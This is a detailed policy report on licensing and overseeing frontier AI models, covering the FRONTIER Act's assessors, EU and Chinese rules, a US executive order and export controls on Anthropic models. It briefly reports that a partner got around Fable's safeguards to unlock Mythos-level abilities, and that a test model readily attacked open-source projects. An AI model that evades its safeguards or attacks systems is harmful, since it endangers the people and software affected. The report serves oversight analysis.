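Someone has to write exact requirements for each licence condition, such as cyber tests, data records or a minimum security level, and someone has to check that developers meet them. Few people outside the frontier developers have the skills for either job. If a government relied on the developers' own experts, the standards would be better informed, but the people writing them would work for the companies being regulated.

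### Four separate tasks

A legislature first decides, in law, which harms to prevent and how much risk to accept. Specialists then write technical standards that turn the law's aims into tests, limits and record-keeping rules. Testers examine a particular model or company against those standards. Finally, somebody with legal authority decides what happens to the model.

Suppose a law forbade the release of any model that gives beginners substantial help in making a biological weapon. The standard would specify a harmless laboratory trial comparing beginners who use the model with beginners who don't, including the number of participants, which of the model's safeguards to switch off, and how large a difference between the groups counts as substantial. The testers would run the trial. If 6% of beginners succeeded without the model and 9% with it, but the difference could easily be due to chance,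 an official would still have to approve the model, refuse it or order a bigger trial.

Microbiologists can design that trial better than legislators can, but they have no special claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, and voters can't remove them if they choose badly. The FRONTIER Act would only partly separate the technical work from that decision. Congress would set the benefit-risk test, but unless regulations supplied a method, a private assessor would have to choose how to weigh a small chance of mass death against cheaper software.

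An organisation that does several of the tasks also has less reason to look for its own mistakes. If an institute refused a model because of its own faulty test, it would have to admit the fault to reverse the decision. But testers learn from running tests, as UK AISI did when it improved its supply-chain simulation after the first results, and separating the tasks completely would waste what they learn. Testers should therefore be able to get a standard changed quickly, even if somebody else has to approve the change.

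### The candidates

| Candidate | Best suited to | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Supervising and deciding | Clear responsibility for safety | Has to recruit everyone from scratch |
| Existing department with CAISI | Standards and testing | Already works with developers | May also have to promote the industry |
| International standards bodies | Stable methods and record formats | Several countries can share one standard | Slow, and companies supply many of the experts |
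| Expert panel | Advice and warnings | Attracts specialists who would not become officials | Part-time, with little power of its own |
| Private assessors | Testing and inspection | Can change methods and hire quickly | May depend on the developers for income |

CAISI already has the relationships that an American regulator would need. California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models* reports that in 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, building on agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024. But its legal position is weaker. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorised it, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and purpose in June 2025. A later secretary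 could presumably change both again.

Lawmakers proposed several arrangements in the summer of 2026. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a June House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would develop standards and voluntary guidance, led by a director chosen by the Commerce secretary. Later that month, a text from the House Science Committee (2026) proposed a Center for AI Security and Innovation, also in Commerce, overseen by an Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, does not mention CAISI and would give most of the work to a different new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If Congress passed the last two without reconciling them, the Commerce Department could have two under secretaries with overlapping duties.

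Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to develop the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that the benchmarks will be classified, which would keep outside researchers from checking them for errors.

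International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write standards by consensus among national delegations. This works well for matters that change slowly, such as the format of a training-data record, but less well for deciding what counts as a dangerous cyber ability. Europe's standards bodies missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing their AI Act standards. Politics also limits how international such standards can be. The June draft would have had the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology form standards coalitions with like-minded governments. According to FedScoop, the draft expressly excluded China, which has written its own standards for data and labelling.

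### Principles or detailed rules

A standard can set a principle, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", or a rule, such as the exact procedure a developer must follow when it tests for dangerous abilities. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that is unsure which precautions would work best, but they take more work to enforce because the regulator has to judge each case.

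A rule written in April 2026, for example, might have required every developer to test its model on UK AISI's "The Last Ones". By December, the newest models were getting perfect scores on the harder Zero Energy. A developer could still have complied with the rule, but the regulator would have learned very little from the result.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The first two assumptions fit what is known about testing. The third is less certain, because a developer may not want to find a fault that would delay its product.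 UK AISI, rather than the developer, built the test in which Astra so readily attacked open-source projects.

Without close supervision, regulating by broad principle would amount to self-regulation, because a regulator with no experts can only accept the developer's reading of the principle. A legislature can also set exact rules for some licence conditions and broad principles for others. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or a duty to keep fingerprints of training data can be an exact rule from the start, while the adequacy of a model's safeguards may have to remain a matter of judgement for years.

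The FRONTIER Act combines the two. Its benefit-risk test is a principle. In the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. Assessors would propose the detailed benchmarks and methods. An outdated benchmark could therefore be replaced without a vote in Congress, but two assessors could apply the same principle quite differently.

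### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU had outsiders write the middle layer of standards, between the AI Act's broad duties and each developer's own procedures. The Commission's AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and governance inside companies. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the groups and wrote the text.

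The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. Even so, writing it took less than ten months, which is fast for a document that covers topics from copyright policies to the security of model weights.

Developers still had influence even though the chairs were independent. AI companies had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that they had privileged access. Some contact was unavoidable, because only the developers knew how their systems worked and what a requirement would cost. A licensing law could make their influence easier to trace by requiring the drafters to publish notes of their meetings and explain each important change between drafts.

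The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, with up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel cannot block a release. Its main value is that scientists outside the AI Office can start an inquiry that the office might not have started, although they need enough information about a model to suspect a problem.

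### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but not the developers. Large developers would instead have to register. They could not lawfully develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and would face a fine of $10,000 a day if they lacked one. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject it because a model is dangerous.

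An IVO would face a much harder examination. It would apply to the Under Secretary with a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, measurements and methods it would use to assess a developer;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as technology and companies change;
- any subcontractors it proposes to use;
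- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of the subcontractors.

Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models it assessed reached an acceptable level of risk mitigation. An official who read those words literally would license nobody, because no existing set of tests can ensure that a frontier model is acceptably safe. Under a looser reading, any applicant with a plausible plan might get a licence. The regulations would need to specify what evidence is enough, such as a record of finding faults deliberately planted in a test model.

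The Under Secretary could form expert panels on specific catastrophic risks to advise on whether to grant or revoke licences. A panel of biologists, for example, could judge whether an applicant's laboratory trial was large enough to detect a dangerous effect. The panels would only advise, and the bill leaves their formation to regulations. Without further rules on conflicts of interest, a panel might include people who had recently worked for a developer or hoped to work for one.

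An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a small specialist that could not assess a whole company. The subcontractor would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and qualifications. The IVO would remain fully responsible for the subcontracted work, such as a biological test run by an outside laboratory.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on six grounds. The examples in this table are invented:

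| Ground for revocation | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | It names cyber experts who never joined |
| The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously weakens its work | It skips the promised tests with safeguards off |
| A change compromises its independence | A developer's parent company buys a large stake in it |
| Models it verified do not reach acceptable risk mitigation | A verified model turns out to have almost no protection against theft |
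| New technology makes its methods obsolete | Every new model gets full marks on its hardest test |
| It breaks its legal duties | It submits its six-monthly report three months late |

Under an exception to the fourth ground, the IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the developer's failure to make them was the cause. This is fair to a careful assessor whose client ignored it. But it also gives an assessor worried about losing its licence a reason to recommend every precaution it can think of, so that at least one covers whatever goes wrong. The developer would then have trouble telling which recommendations were urgent.

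### Trahan's changes of November 2026

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would guarantee evaluators' access to developers, have the government assign evaluators, and create an Office of AI Security. Each change addresses a weakness in the July text, but how well it does so depends on the bill's detailed wording, which the summary does not include.

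The July text, for example, requires developers to give assessors whatever access is "reasonably necessary" for an assessment. A developer and an assessor could argue for weeks about whether that includes a model's full reasoning or a version of the model without safeguards. A guarantee of access would help most if it listed such items or let the government settle the dispute within a few days.

Trahan might advance the bill without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes as of 1 December, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). According to the same report, the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the bill's prospects in Congress, though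 the president could still veto it.

Trahan's update would also leave more room for state rules on assessors. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party auditing and independent verification. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that under the November version, state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. That could matter in California and in Illinois, where SB 315 is, according to Mondaq, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models.

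### SB 813 and AB 1405

California's governor signed two bills on AI assessors in 2026, after amendments. The first version of SB 813, from 2025, was closer to the FRONTIER Act than the first version of AB 1405, from the same year. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and could have withdrawn the designation for reasons much like those in the House bill, such as lost independence or obsolete methods. The more modest AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and allowed members of the public to report an enrolled auditor's misconduct.

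The first version of SB 813 would have licensed assessors and the first version of AB 1405 would have registered them, in the same sense that those terms apply to developers. A register is cheap and lets a customer check whether an auditor has a history of complaints, but it does not show that the auditor knows how to test a frontier model. A licence can show this if the official who grants it has the expertise to judge the application.

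The original SB 813 also offered developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by a certified model. This would have encouraged companies to volunteer for certification, but it would also have made a lenient certificate valuable, since a developer could have used it to avoid paying the victims of an accident. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect the assessor, making a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

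That immunity may be necessary to attract assessors, because one large claim could bankrupt a small firm. But it removes the threat of a lawsuit for ordinary carelessness, and the fines in the bill's section on verification apply to developers. The main penalty an IVO would risk for careless work is losing its licence.

### Assessors that depend on their clients

Under the July text, each very large developer would choose its own IVO. The bill bars large developers and their yearly auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the result. It leaves conflicts of interest for IVOs to the Under Secretary's regulations, even though IVOs would make the harder judgements.

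An ordinary fee can be enough to make an assessor reluctant to criticize the developer paying it. If six very large developers shared three assessors equally, each assessor would lose half its business when one client left. Even if the developer never mentioned this, an assessor that wanted to be hired again could describe a serious weakness as a minor one.

Evidence from another industry suggests that auditors hired by the companies they check do misreport results, and that governments can reduce this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the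 auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment would achieve alone. Measuring smoke is also much easier than assessing a frontier model, because a second team can repeat the measurement and get a clear answer. Still, the experiment supports Trahan's proposal that the government assign evaluators, and suggests that the government should also control their pay. The July bill already allows for repeat visits through the extra assessments that the Under Secretary could order.

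Assignment could not be very random if only a few assessors were qualified. Each new assessor would also need time to learn the developer's systems, and a developer might reasonably object to showing its secrets to a different firm every year. Assigning an IVO for three years and then replacing it would be a workable compromise, as long as the developer could not veto the replacement.

Whoever picks the assessor, the reporting rules give it some protection from pressure by the developer. An IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot see the finished version first and ask for changes. Employees could tell an assessor about problems that the records conceal, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft protected them, according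 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Methods that fall behind

Supporters say private assessors would keep up with the technology better than officials could. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) calls IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the idea and promotes it to legislators, wants a competitive market in which licensed organisations improve their methods and lose their licences if their work proves unreliable.

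Competition among assessors would produce better tests only if their customers wanted them, and a developer that chooses its own assessor might well prefer one that asks for less. Having the government assign assessors would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the competition, because an IVO with excellent methods would get no more work than a mediocre one. The government could restore some competition by giving more assignments to assessors whose findings held up in a repeat assessment.

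The threat of revocation is also of limited use. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO with poor methods could go for years without a visible failure. And if there were only three IVOs, revoking one's licence would leave several developers without an assessor and overload the other two. The bill also calls for rules on when an IVO must take corrective action. Officials might use these rules more often, for instance to give an IVO 60 days to replace an outdated test.

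### Too few experts and too little money

All of these remedies need officials who can tell a good assessment from a bad one. The British government has invested much more in this expertise than the American one. UK AISI said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including office space and computing, $10 million would pay for 25 people. The $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorised for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029 would pay for 250.

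The FRONTIER Act does not include that money. It creates the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions, and the summary of the bill from Rep. Trahan's office lists no section on funding. The fees it would collect from large developers could cover only the cost of registration. The Commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, which is unusual for a post at that level. Senators therefore could not question a candidate's qualifications before the appointment.

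The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, covering safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to models and frameworks count as significant. That would be hard even for experienced staff, and an Under Secretary who also had to recruit the staff would probably borrow heavily from what developers and would-be assessors had already written. Trahan's proposed Office of AI Security would give the Under Secretary an organisation, which would help considerably if Congress funded it and let it offer competitive salaries.

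Private assessors would not solve the shortage, because they would recruit from the same small group of people as CAISI and the developers. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, and their independence from the AI industry.

A shortage could also delay the whole system. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, or within 90 days after the developer reached that size, whichever was later. If no applicant qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Suppose Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the regulations were issued on time in late August, and the first licence took another six months. Developers could then wait until late February 2029 to hire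 an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that August.

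## Does any government already approve frontier models before release?

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, but China and the European Union already have rules in force, and the US government has held back frontier models without a licensing law. Whether any of this amounts to approval depends on an authority's legal power to block a model before release, the criteria it applies, and how a developer could challenge the decision.

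| Rules | Can an authority refuse before release? | Criteria | Ways to challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, public AI services | In practice yes, though the rules call it a filing | Mostly what the service may and may not answer | General administrative law |
| EU, models with systemic risk | No, but it can restrict or withdraw them later | Duties in the AI Act | A hearing, then the EU courts |
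| US, Executive Order 14409 | No | Classified tests of cyber ability | None created by the order |
| US, export controls | Only for access by foreign nationals | National security | Very limited |
| California, New York, Illinois | No | Disclosure and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | State courts |

### China's filing procedure

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures covers generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. A company that offers one to the public must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

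The company applies to the CAC's office in its province. It submits the assessment, its labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and can test the model before the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The authorities publish the names of services that complete the procedure. A company that builds its product on another company's filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

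The technical committee that wrote China's 2024 rules on training data also set the tests for the assessment. A company needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The risks are the 29 kinds of prohibited content, plus wrong answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An assessor puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

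Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses. At least 300 questions are sampled from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. With samples of the minimum size, a model could answer 15 questions it should have refused, give 100 unacceptable answers in the larger test, and still pass.

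That tolerance may be reasonable for insults or false advertising, but not for instructions that help somebody make a weapon. None of these tests measures whether a model can break into a company network or evade its developer's control. China's procedure therefore examines models closely, but for different dangers than most Western licensing proposals address.

The CAC counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Most of these services are far from the frontier.

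Companies wait for the result of their filing before they launch generative AI services, although the written procedure looks more like notification than approval. Article 17 refers to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, under which a company files within ten working days after its service starts and the regulator accepts a complete file within 30 working days. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance by asking them batches of questions. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, that the company had to guess what to change, and that the process took months.

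The process may be called a "filing" because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are rules of that kind. A company could therefore argue that the CAC has no power to make it wait for permission. The Measures set out no appeal, but the company could ask for a review or sue under general administrative law. A company that needs the same regulator to accept its next product has a strong reason not to sue.

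The Measures exempt research and internal use, as long as the company does not offer the service to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it on its own projects without filing anything. In practice, China licenses the deployment of public services but not the development of models.

### The European Union and three American states

In the EU, a developer can release a general-purpose model without prior approval. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. The developer must also test such a model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

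These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before that date comply. Under the Code of Practice, developers normally send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model. The office may therefore not read the case for release until customers are already using the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or order the developer to withdraw or recall it, though those orders would do little about a model with published weights.

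Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer facing a penalty of that size has good reason to discuss a risky model with the AI Office before release, so the office may have some influence over launches it cannot block. The Commission's enforcement powers were four months old in December 2026. An evaluation followed by a hearing could easily take longer than that, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use its powers.

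Three American states rely on disclosure and audits, and none can refuse a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits. Developers could face a penalty under these laws for breaking their own published frameworks, but they may still comply in full if they publish a worrying test result and release the model anyway.

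### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government became directly involved in releases after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences.

In May, the White House prepared an order on government review of frontier models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The draft ruled out mandatory approval but would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. The White House had already invited technology executives to the signing when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against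 the order overnight. President Trump cancelled the event, saying he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to threaten the American lead over China.

On 2 June he signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which reduced the 90 days to 30. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access and help it choose the trusted partners. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the public launch could be considerably later.

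The review covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review. The order also sets out no response if the government finds a serious problem, apart from collaboration on who gets early access.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still create a licence and agencies keep any powers other laws give them. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misclassified its model could not sue under the order.

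The first reactions differed sharply. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a "fiction" and warned that officials could use such orders to control other aspects of AI, including content.

Ropes & Gray, a law firm, noted that developers might not know in advance whether their models met the classified threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. A foreign developer would also have to give its model to a US intelligence agency, which its own government might not welcome. The firm expected that companies that stayed out could face informal pressure as their competitors joined.

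### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as those abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

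*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The government said that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If so, the government would have needed another reason to restrict Anthropic alone, such as Mythos's greater abilities.

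BIS sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, BIS cited two authorities in the letter: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that BIS uses to restrict exports to foreign military-intelligence users.

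An export licence is a real licence, but this requirement concerned who could use the models, not whether Anthropic could release them. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify citizenship. Customers were also already using both models, so the letter worked as a recall rather than a decision before release.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions the letter's legal basis. Under American rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. People who use a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. Commerce could argue that each answer is released to the user, but the letter placed the requirement on the models themselves and did not specify which controlled information they might reveal. BIS has also said that potential access alone is not a release, which makes it harder to cover answers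 nobody has requested yet.

A developer would find it hard to bring this argument before a judge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual procedures for judicial review, although a company could still claim that the government had violated the Constitution.

The controls lasted 18 days. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export them. According to his letter, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. The last commitment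 could give the government a say in the release of future models.

Lutnick also announced on social media that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No published rule explained what Anthropic had to do to get that approval, or how another company could get it.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like the government picking the customers. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

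On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction had lasted 12 days, less than the 30-day period in the order. But the voluntary framework for such reviews was not due until 1 August, so OpenAI accepted the government's request before the official terms existed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a broad shift in power from developers to the government.

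The administration completed the framework on time and invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* relays Axios' reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. It also quotes an official as saying that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

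Secrecy was a particular problem for smaller developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

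Keeping the cyber tests secret is easy to defend, but the administration could publish deadlines, the rules for choosing partners and a procedure for resolving disputes without revealing the tests. Unless these are public, a developer cannot show that officials have departed from their own rules.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document has four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

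The Accord is voluntary and suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring, a law firm, saw it as moving in the opposite direction from the June order because the companies would now do most of the checking. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

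None of the four layers lets the government decide whether a model is released. A board committee might stop a release, but it would answer to the company. An auditor might find that the controls do not work, but the company could ignore the finding without breaking any law that the Accord creates.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted the next day that nothing released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days (until about mid-February 2027) to consider how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and the control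 of models.

The Accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees review compliance by the same date. Outsiders could easily notice a missed deadline if the companies announced their auditors, but the White House statement included no penalty.

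Meanwhile, the government's testing body had become weaker. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change hoped it would bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that political officials could suppress or alter its findings, which would be especially serious if those findings decided which models a company could release.

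### Is this already licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States has had a licensing system in practice since the summer. It accepts that no single step created the system, but says the steps together let the president decide the standards for a new model, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The export controls matter most to this argument, because any developer that saw Anthropic lose two models at once would hesitate to refuse a request.

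The think tank also considers the administration's record with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to designate a "supply chain risk". It warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or approve one company's model while delaying a competitor's, but it does not report that either has happened. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the president holding such power without public rules or court review.

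The administration describes its actions differently. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and developers formally choose whether to take part in reviews. According to S&P Global, a member of Congress asked Under Secretary Kessler, who heads BIS, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler defended the Anthropic letter, saying it was based on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said sending an is-informed letter is a different process from issuing a licence.

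Kessler's distinction is correct, but it does little to help a developer. The letter requires the company to obtain a licence before it can resume the export. For a company that cannot separate foreign users from Americans, this has the same effect as an order to shut down.

The two cases support a narrower conclusion than the think tank draws. Anthropic received a legally binding restriction after its models were in use, while OpenAI limited a model before its public launch only because the government asked. A licence would give the government legal power to decide before release. The threat of another letter might have the same effect, particularly since Lutnick spoke of approving Fable and OpenAI waited for clearance. But two cases in one month do not establish how the government will treat every later model. A developer openly declining a request to delay would provide a stronger test.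 If the government then let the launch go ahead, it would be hard to dispute that such requests are voluntary, but a second export-control letter would make the think tank's case much stronger.

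## When could a regulator refuse, suspend or revoke permission?

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. LawAI, a research institute, argues that improvised action of this kind gives the affected company no due process and that Congress should replace it with legislation. Several proposals now before Congress would settle in advance what can trigger an order, who issues it and how a developer can challenge it. Most would let the government stop a model without requiring its developer to get permission first.

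### From a correction to prison

A regulator can refuse permission before an activity starts, suspend it for a time, or revoke it permanently. If an outsider found a way around a licensed chatbot's biology filter, the regulator might suspend the licence until the company repaired the filter. If the company had known about the flaw and hidden the test results, the regulator might revoke the licence.

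Smaller faults call for milder measures. A corrective order gives the developer a deadline to fix a fault while customers keep using the model. A condition limits how the model can be used, for example by reserving its hacking abilities for vetted security firms.

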